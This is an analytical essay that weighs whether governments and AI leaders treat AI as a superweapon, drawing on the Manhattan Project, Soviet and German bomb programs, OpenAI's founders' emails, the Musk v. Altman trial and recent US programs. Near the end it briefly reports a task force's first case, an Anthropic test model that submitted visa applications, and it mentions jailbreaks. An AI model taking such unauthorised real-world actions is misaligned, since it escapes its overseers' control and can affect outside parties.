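In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that one bomb carried by boat might destroy an entire port. He asked for an official to keep in touch with the physicists and help them find private funding. Roosevelt heard about the letter in October and set up a committee on uranium. Early in 1940 the military provided $6,000. Union Carbide had already refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. The American project eventually cost $2 billion, more than 300,000 times the first grant.

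Many officials in Washington regarded uranium as a curiosity, as an analyst who saw only the $6,000 grant would have inferred, but the grant also suited the state of the science. Physicists still had to learn whether graphite absorbed too many neutrons before anyone could sensibly spend millions on a reactor. Many also thought a bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily. Niels Bohr said in April 1939 that making a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country.

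Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, overturned that estimate in the spring of 1940 by calculating that a bomb would need a few kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. The British government asked a group of physicists, the MAUD committee, to check their argument. The committee reported in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough and that a bomb would take about two or three years to build. Winston Churchill decided to build one. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the report that October, and Roosevelt told him to explore the idea.

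Governments therefore spent heavily only once officials believed both that a bomb would be decisive and that they could have one before the war ended. Someone who holds only the first belief may reasonably spend very little. Low spending on AI could likewise mean that officials doubt it will be a superweapon, or that they expect it to become one but think that is decades away.

Once committed, the American government built on an industrial scale. The Army took over in 1942 and named the program the Manhattan Project. It employed around 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944 and cost roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. Its managers paid for several ways of making bomb material at once, before knowing which would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on compartmentalization, the rule that people should know only what their jobs required. Most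 workers at the big plants did not know what they were making, and some scientists complained that the rule slowed their research. A manager who expected only a useful new explosive would have had little reason to accept that delay.

Control over materials was less complete. In March 1943 American officials licensed the export of 700 pounds of uranium oxide and 720 pounds of uranium nitrate to the Soviet Union, according to records in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950). Later that year they licensed 25 pounds of uranium metal and 1,000 grams of heavy water. These amounts were small compared with the fifty tons of oxide that Roosevelt's uranium committee had considered acquiring in 1939. The licensing officials may not have known about the bomb project, or someone may have feared that a refusal would reveal it. Either way, an observer would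 have been wrong to conclude from the licenses that Washington did not believe in an atomic weapon.

### Soviet leaders had the evidence and waited

Soviet leaders learned what British physicists thought almost as soon as Roosevelt did. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941 through John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviets. Nobody acted on it. Holloway says this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow, which made a bomb three years away a low priority, and because Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the report was disinformation. Leading Soviet scientists had also told the government in 1941 that military use of fission was not yet practical, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

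In September 1942 Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium and report whether a bomb was possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in 1943. His starting resources included 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. In 1944 the laboratory had about 100 staff, including support workers. In September of that year Kurchatov told Beria that he had been studying some 3,000 pages of new material on the foreign work, and that the Soviet effort remained completely unsatisfactory. Even in May 1945, he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people.

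The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 changed Stalin's priorities. Two weeks later the Soviet government created a special committee to run a crash program, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Although the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet people and devastated the west of the country, by 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Soviet leaders had made the bomb a top priority nearly four years after the MAUD report arrived. They had received intelligence that a bomb was feasible, but they learned from Hiroshima that it worked and that the United States would use it.

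Stalin's public statements, unlike his budget, gave little sign of how much he wanted an atomic bomb. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Holloway explains that Soviet policy was to get a bomb as fast as possible and, until then, to appear unafraid in order to keep the Americans from gaining any diplomatic benefit from theirs.

However, Stalin's crash program does not show that he thought the first owner of the bomb could dominate everyone else. He expected no major war for twenty or thirty years, and he blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States was still the only nuclear power. He seems to have wanted a bomb mainly so that Washington could not use its own to pressure him. A government may spend enormously on a weapon because it fears being without one, even if it doubts that having one first would be decisive.

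### An exaggerated rival

American urgency also depended on the fear of a strong German bomb program, which was reasonable at first. When war broke out in 1939, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted to the military uses of fission, according to Badash and colleagues. But the German project was much weaker than the Allies feared. It had stalled by 1943, and Holloway cites an estimate that it involved only about 1,000 people overall.

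Officials who overestimate a rival can spend as much on a weapon as officials who think the weapon is exceptionally powerful. Suppose losing a race would do 1,000 units of damage to a country and a crash program would remove the risk. An official who sees a 40 percent chance that the enemy will win should spend up to 400 units on the program, while one who sees a 4 percent chance should spend no more than 40, even though they agree entirely about the weapon. The same problem arises when American officials justify spending on AI by pointing to China.

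Fear of Germany cannot explain everything the project did, though. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested a bomb in July and supplied two for use against Japan in August. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the project, by then a very large organization, was close to finishing its work.

### How secrecy became law

During the war, much of the secrecy around fission in print was voluntary. From 1943, the Office of Censorship asked American periodicals not to mention atomic energy, but it could not compel them, according to Physics Today. Early in 1946, a group of physicists submitted a nuclear physics textbook to the publisher McGraw-Hill. They argued that any physicist could have worked out its contents from recent physics literature and the government's published account of the project, by Henry Smyth. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today,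 describes the legal position as unclear.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Ordinary classification requires an official to decide that a particular piece of information needs protection, but restricted data was secret as soon as it existed, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". Read literally, the law made calculations on these subjects secret even if a physicist did them alone at home.

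Mark and Scher offer the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. But Congress passed it a year after Hiroshima, when the bomb had already been shown to work. During the war, when secrecy mattered most, the government enforced secrecy without it. The lack of a similar law for AI is therefore only weak evidence that officials do not expect a superweapon.

### What carries over to AI

Some of this history would probably repeat with any superweapon. A few researchers may see the danger years before their governments do, published results may help a rival, and leaders may hold good intelligence without acting on it. AI is very different from fission in other respects, which affects how an observer should interpret the same behavior.

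Only a government would buy an atomic bomb, so no company lost customers by keeping the technology secret. When a physicist's brother at the Radio Corporation of America raised the idea of patenting a uranium reactor, the company was not interested. An AI company that hides a finished model gives up revenue, so its secrecy is stronger evidence that it believes it has a superweapon than secrecy was in 1942. Hiding only its methods is weaker evidence, because doing so may protect its revenue.

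Governments also have powers in wartime that they rarely use in peace. The Manhattan Project could take over land and claim scarce labor and materials ahead of civilian industry. Private companies now do most AI development with very little government oversight, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. A president who believed that AI was a superweapon might still struggle to take control of these companies, so the absence of a new Manhattan Project is weaker evidence of disbelief than it would be during a world war.

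Bomb material was scarce and easier to guard than ideas. According to the CERN Courier, scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued that the project's underlying ideas could not stay secret and that other countries could make bombs if they had fissionable material. Groves tried to control that material, and claimed in December 1945 that the United States had 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. He was too optimistic, because the Soviets soon found large deposits in their zone of Germany. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and Mark and Scher compare them to fissile material.

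The Manhattan Project had no good equivalent of model weights. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but they still needed uranium mines, reactors and chemical plants, and did not test a copy until August 1949. A thief who has a model's weights needs only enough computers to run it. People who believe AI is a superweapon therefore have reason to guard the weights even more closely than Groves guarded the bomb's design.

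### What belief looked like in practice

Governments began doing the things described below once they thought a bomb was within reach, although some scientists began earlier. Officials who think a superweapon is possible but remote should not be expected to do all of them.

1. Scientists withheld important results before any government ordered them to, and gave up prompt credit for their discoveries.

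2. Governments paid for several technical routes at once. Holloway finds this in both the American and the Soviet programs. It wastes money, and makes sense mainly when delay would be worse than waste.

3. Leaders put the project ahead of other urgent needs, as Stalin did in a ruined country.

4. They kept the secret from allies and from most of their own staff. President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Kurchatov could not reveal which of his ideas came from spies, so many Soviet scientists assumed that another group was working on the same problems.

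5. They denied materials to rivals by force. Groves ordered the bombing of a German plant that had made uranium metal. American troops also removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area of Germany that was due to pass to the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

6. They took great trouble to learn how far their rivals had got. Groves sent a mission to Europe to investigate the German project, and the Soviets sent physicists to Germany within days of the victory.

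## Statements by leaders, public and private

When leaders say in public that the first to build AGI will dominate everyone else, the statement usually commits them to nothing, and they often have something to gain from making it. Private emails and sworn testimony are less useful as advertising, although the people writing or testifying may still be trying to persuade someone. If leaders predicted a decisive advantage only to audiences they wanted to win over, that would be a reason to doubt they believed it.

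### Public claims and the speakers' interests

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. TRENDS's *The AI Technology Race and Great Power Rivalry* quotes him as a sign that this belief is growing among officials. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar statement by Trump from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither leader explained what winning would mean.

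American companies have usually been more specific about what they want from the government. *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote the policies they wanted. Most of these examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, in which one of the four describes the research.

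| Speaker | Claim | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, April 2018 | Restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead | Lighter regulation, after a scandal over users' data |
| Marc Andreessen, investor, 2023 | The greatest risk of AI is that China "wins global dominance" | Less safety regulation of the industry his firm invests in |
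| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The survival of the free world is at stake | Returns for the fund he started soon afterwards, which invests in energy, chips and data centers |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, October 2024 | Allied democracies should build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips | Slower progress by Chinese competitors |
| Alexandr Wang, then of Scale AI, January 2025 | "America Must Win the AI War" | Military contracts, of which Scale had won one worth $249 million in 2022 |
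| OpenAI, in comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, 2025 | American AI should prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's | Faster data center construction, more government customers and looser copyright rules |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in those comments and cited it to support every proposal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

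Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's Amodei argues that America wins by denying China advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company would probably have made its argument whether or not it believed AI would give a decisive advantage, so the arguments are very weak evidence of that belief.

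But they aren't evidence of insincerity either. Transformer accepts that some of these people are true believers with legitimate concerns. Aschenbrenner published his essay before he started his fund, and anyone who agreed with the essay would have wanted to invest that way. (Like spending on data centers, though, the fund tells us little about whether he believes in a superweapon.)

Claims about AGI are also unusually hard to check, so an executive could exaggerate for years without being proved wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI concern a future too vague and distant for anyone to verify them now, while the investment they attract arrives immediately.

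### When forecasts change the policy

Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that people who predict AI will become a military secret may help bring this about. He was responding to the 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, published a week earlier. He uses "securitization" to mean moving decisions about AI from civilians and companies to the national security agencies.

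Leicht thinks several groups gain by calling this inevitable. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government to shut out newer competitors, and defense contractors would get more contracts. Safety advocates could win over Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary commercial product. Others in Washington hear these groups and start rewriting their own proposals in terms of national security, to fit the policy they think is coming. Money and draft legislation follow, and the forecast begins to come true even though nobody has shown it was right.

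When he wrote, Leicht saw little sign that the American government was taking control. Its military AI contracts were a tiny part of the defense budget, and he found no indication that the Pentagon was hiring leading researchers or buying chips on a massive scale. Commercial competition was already producing rapid progress at investors' expense, so officials had little reason to interfere. The government has become more forceful since then, as its 2026 order to Anthropic about foreign nationals shows. The forecasters may have persuaded officials, or they may have correctly predicted how officials would react to more capable AI. Leicht had conceded that the forecasters might be right.

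Ten officials who call AI a strategic weapon may all be repeating one argument they heard from the same companies and think tanks. If so, their statements should not count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025 pointed out that the first line of Trump's AI plan describes a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

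### OpenAI's emails, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders discussed these questions with each other long before the company had much to sell. Their emails became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder who now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, contains messages from the court case and OpenAI's blog posts.

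In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he proposed using the first general AI for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed safest to him. Under this proposal, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use the technology when it was not obvious what would be good for the world.

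In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if the company won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

In July 2017, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk forwarded an article about Beijing's AI ambitions and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, agreed and set out three stages for the organization, which then had 55 staff: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally a "Government project (when: ??)". People who expected only to build a profitable product would have had little reason to plan for that third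 stage.

That September the founders argued about who would own the for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one.

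OpenAI's founders apparently believed that one owner of AGI might dominate everyone else, which is close to believing that AI is a superweapon. But they didn't explain how the owner would do it, and the owners they worried about most were a company and Musk, with whom they were negotiating. The negotiation is a reason to be cautious about taking their fear of a dictatorship at face value, because it was also a respectable argument for refusing Musk control. Altman and Brockman also wanted Musk's money, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was defending itself against him.

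Some passages are more credible because they embarrassed the people who wrote them. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had not seriously considered what success would mean for control of the world because the idea seemed "so hubristic". This suggests they were sincere when they raised the danger, but also that for some time their belief had hardly affected their actions.

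### Testimony under oath

The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. On May 12 Altman testified that Musk's demand for control had made him "extremely uncomfortable". According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he recalled the co-founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of the company if he died, and Musk replying that maybe he should pass it to his children. The American Bazaar quotes Altman as saying that one reason for starting OpenAI was that "we didn't think any one person should be in control of AGI".

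Altman had a company to protect, and Musk wanted tens of billions of dollars and Altman's removal. Sutskever, who also testified, estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). An oath deters witnesses from inventing events more than from exaggerating their beliefs, since a prosecutor could hardly prove that a witness secretly expected less of AGI. Altman's testimony is fairly believable mainly because the 2017 emails support it.

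The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The dispute was about OpenAI's structure, and the judge had warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to SecurityWeek. The verdict is therefore not evidence of what anyone believed about AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist paid $5,000 an hour to testify for Musk's side, described a "winner-take-all" struggle over AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). But he was giving his opinion as an outside expert, and he called the struggle itself a threat to humanity.

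Witnesses before Congress can also face penalties for lying, but they may be addressing the people who approve their contracts. Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 that China was outspending the United States on AI, and that the winner would be the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". This is closer to Ding's view that adoption decides the contest than to the idea that the first owner of a superweapon dominates.

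### Do the private statements match the public ones?

Leaders' public and private statements about the danger of a single owner of AI match quite well. In a 2015 interview quoted in OccupySF's *Open AI's Pitch to Trump*, Altman asked how anyone could decide whether that owner should be Google, the American government, the Chinese government or ISIS. He was saying much the same to Musk in private. Musk has been consistent too. In July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

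OpenAI's statements changed mainly in whom they treated as the dangerous owner of AI. In 2015 Altman treated ownership by the American government as part of the danger, while OpenAI's 2025 comments called for American-led AI to prevail over China's. Altman may have changed his mind as China's AI industry grew, and Musk's 2017 email shows that the founders had already worried about China. But by 2025 OpenAI also wanted a great deal from Washington, which would explain the new emphasis just as well.

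A private statement can also be a sales pitch. In a 25-minute phone call days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman told him that the industry would achieve AGI during his administration. The Japan Times (2025), citing three people familiar with the call, reports that Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the center of Trump's AI agenda.

### What officials said

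Trump did not respond to this forecast as if it described a superweapon. Later that month he announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI. OpenAI stressed the plan's geopolitical benefits, but Trump spoke almost entirely about civilian ones, as Leicht points out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That opinion suited an administration that wanted to sell American technology widely, so his statement is also weaker evidence of what he believes.

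Officials under President Biden took the idea of a decisive advantage more seriously. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, key members of the administration grew more concerned that AGI was near and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. Axios reported in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". Officials are often franker when journalists agree not to name them, but these officials were leaving office and may have wanted their successors to continue their policies.

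Their most important measure, the export controls on advanced chips, doesn't fit this account perfectly. WIRED traced the controls to several people, including Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House on technology. The government announced them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so they could not have been a response to the alarm about AGI that grew afterward. Some officials may have expected AGI earlier than their colleagues did, or they may have wanted to slow China's military and industry generally. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a gradual shift from concern about anyone misusing AI to concern that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Officials who can't say what the advantage would be may worry about it without having a superweapon in mind.

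Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, often warned in public about rapidly improving AI and its security risks. Leicht notes that Sullivan was very careful not to simply recommend that the government run AI development. One might expect someone convinced that a superweapon was a few years away to recommend it, though Sullivan may have thought that companies would build AI faster than the government would.

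Surveys could show whether such views are typical. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI experts in 2023, and Rendall and colleagues report the results. The experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators and intelligence professionals, about how a national project could work. Neither source adequately measures what officials believe, because Grace's respondents were AI experts forecasting technology and the interviews were not a representative poll of officials.

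### Fear of AI without belief in a weapon

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan that life under communism was better than nuclear war. With that outlook, OpenAI would lose a close race rather than risk destroying the world to win it. Someone who thinks this way may still expect AI to be more powerful than any weapon.

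The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to that month's newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, although he judged current models to be low-risk. That same month, Altman and Amodei were among the chief executives who called for slower development on safety grounds, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

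Hubinger's figure is not an estimate of how likely AI is to let one country defeat another. A person could accept it and still think that nobody will ever control AI well enough to use it as a superweapon. Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading companies when he resigned, which is better evidence of sincere belief than a newspaper advertisement, but he was warning about extinction.

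## US government AI programs: promises and budgets

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on the security risks of trade with China, recommended in its annual report that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and did not ask for a government laboratory. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give the industry a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which requires suppliers to fill DX-rated orders before lower-rated ones.

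Congress has not created the program. It took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

Neither the proposal nor Congress's response is strong evidence of what decision-makers believe about AGI. The commissioners had no budget to spend on AGI, so they gave up nothing by making the proposal. Congress ignores much of the advice it receives, and it would probably have ignored this advice too if most members had never thought about AGI. But congressional leaders who expected a superweapon within a few years would have had good reason to do more than order a study.

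### The Genesis Mission

A year later, in November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission. Like the Commission, the order compared its effort to the Manhattan Project, citing the urgency and ambition of both, but it did not adopt the Commission's goal. It assigned the mission to the Energy Department, several of whose national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The department is building a computing platform that will let researchers train scientific models on federal data and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The purpose is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

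Genesis therefore applies AI to science and does not itself set out to build AGI. The first large round of awards shows what this involves. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects under a $293 million call for applications, or about $1 million each on average. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project that uses AI to help deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Others deal with critical minerals, chip design and fusion power. (The department can still cancel any of these awards before it pays.)

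Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Nobody could enforce the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization across 142 universities. AI companies will supply the advanced models that the research teams use, so in this program the government is a customer for the technology. Genesis does have a military side, since the laboratories that design nuclear warheads take part and national security is one of its three stated fields. But the list of projects looks like what a government would fund if it expected AI to be useful in many kinds of research.

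The target also suggests how much acceleration officials expect. If scientific productivity rose steadily and doubled over ten years, American scientists would do about 14 years of research, at the old rate, in that decade. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to fit a century of weapons development into less than a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, calls it a "decade-long endeavor", which is a strange timetable for anyone who thinks a rival could have a decisive strategic advantage by 2030. Gil may privately expect more, but he has to defend the target before Congress, which gives him reason to choose one he can meet.

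### Where the money comes from

Genesis had no defined budget when Trump announced it. By late November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Companies had promised another $2.5 billion in kind, mostly as computing time and access to their models. These contributions may cost the companies much less than their stated value, and they introduce thousands of scientists to the companies' products.

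The $5 billion the US pledged for AI in scientific research seems to be mostly existing money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that it would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

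Money taken from other programs can still be evidence of conviction. NASA would be making a real sacrifice if it gave up a telescope to pay for AI, but not if it put the Genesis name on AI research that it would have funded anyway. Kratsios's testimony does not make clear which case applies. According to Zhang, Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. If he is right, the department has given up less for AI than the reports implied.

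New money has to come from Congress, which has been reluctant to provide it. For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. The two figures don't cover exactly the same activities, so they can't be compared directly. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

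As of December 5, 2026, the department was operating at fiscal 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law set to expire at midnight on December 11. Congress could pass a full budget or extend the stopgap again.

The size of a president's budget request is better evidence of whether he believes AI is a superweapon than what Congress does with the request, because a president who believes this can ask for the money even if Congress would refuse it. Trump requested $1.2 billion for AI and quantum computing combined.

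### Genesis beside the Manhattan Project and the technology companies

US GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, so a program that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4 percent, would cost about $128 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spending of as much as $740 billion for 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October.

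| Spending | Amount | Share of 2026 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0015% |
| White House request for the AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Federal agencies' commitments to Genesis | over $5 billion | 0.016% |
| A program at the Manhattan Project's peak share | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Planned capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | up to $740 billion | 2.3% |

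On these figures, the Manhattan Project's peak share was about 25 times the share that agencies have committed to Genesis, and more than 250 times the share in the Senate's draft. The four companies will spend $5 billion in about two and a half days.

The first comparison treats the $5 billion as one year's spending. If agencies spread it over five years, the gap with the Manhattan Project grows from 25 times to more than 125. In other ways, the comparison makes Genesis look too small. Genesis is only a year old, and the table compares it with the most expensive year of a program that had started with a $6,000 grant. The Manhattan Project was also a wartime program, and federal spending exceeded 40 percent of GDP in 1944. At its peak, the project took about 1 percent of federal spending. Genesis's $5 billion is about 0.07 percent of the roughly $7.4 trillion the federal government now spends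 each year, so the gap as a share of spending is about 14 times.

None of these adjustments closes the gap, but the difference in purpose is a bigger problem for the comparison. The Manhattan Project aimed to build the weapon itself, while Genesis aims to speed up research with tools that companies have already built. If Congress multiplied Genesis's budget by 25, it would match what the government spent on the bomb, but the government still would not have an AGI program. The ratio is useful mainly for judging officials' language, since calling Genesis a new Manhattan Project describes neither its scale nor its purpose.

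A secret program could also be missing from these figures. During the war the Army hid the bomb's cost in other parts of its budget, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Hiding a program that large would be difficult today. At $128 billion a year, it would cost more than the roughly $115 billion requested for all civilian and military intelligence programs in fiscal 2026. It would also compete with the AI companies for chips, electricity and researchers, and they would notice. A secret program costing a few billion dollars is much more plausible, and public budgets cannot rule it out.

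The comparison with company spending is limited for other reasons. The $740 billion includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, and the companies expect to earn it back from customers. The total shows that a few billion federal dollars would make little difference to the pace of AI development, but it is not direct evidence of what anyone in government believes.

### The Super Intelligence Force

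Officials can also act on a belief by giving someone authority. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

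The name reflects Trump's new term for AI in general. Five days earlier, he had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). When he announced the task force, Trump wrote that many people call the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, according to ABC News's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026). Both comparisons fit a general-purpose technology better than a superweapon.

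The Force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the Force commissioned a report at its first meeting from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models. It also set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Michael will develop a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training).

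The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Both agencies could already do that. One of the Force's main jobs is to carry out an accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

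Clayton has a deadline and a set of committees, but none of Groves's wartime powers. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes preventing overregulation as one of the task force's aims. Someone who thought AI companies were close to completing a superweapon would be unlikely to make that a top priority. Such a person would want the incident-reporting system, but so would anyone worried about accidents or ordinary hacking. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

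An intelligence chief leads the group, which is some evidence the other way because it places AI under a national security official. His colleagues make that evidence weaker, since a consumer protection and competition regulator and a head of personnel are much better suited to managing a new industry than to running a weapons program.

The officials involved also disagree with each other. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton has said that Sacks will lead a study of AI's risks. Kupor insisted to Curi that everyone in the administration agrees that "we need to win", but didn't define winning. The Force's weak powers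 could therefore reflect a bargain between factions, which would reveal little about what any one member expects. However, Trump can settle such arguments, and he told the group not to create a bottleneck for innovation.

### Can a believer leave the spending to companies?

Private investment could explain most of this evidence even if the US government believes AI is a superweapon. Investors are already funding AI at nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. A president who wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first could reasonably conclude that public money was unnecessary and that his main task was to avoid hindering private developers.

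Small government AI budgets are only weak evidence that a government does not believe AI is a superweapon, because companies are already spending so much. Suppose that 70 percent of governments that believe it would leave the spending to companies in this situation, and so would 90 percent of those that don't. Learning that a government has done so then lowers the probability that it believes AI is a superweapon from 20 percent to about 16 percent. Small budgets would be much stronger evidence of disbelief if companies were not spending so heavily.

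Governments also depend on private industry for many technologies that matter in war. They buy steel, electricity and jet engines from companies that sell the same things to civilians, and keep secret only the last steps that turn these products into weapons. If AI is like these technologies, officials can let companies develop it commercially and keep only its military uses secret.

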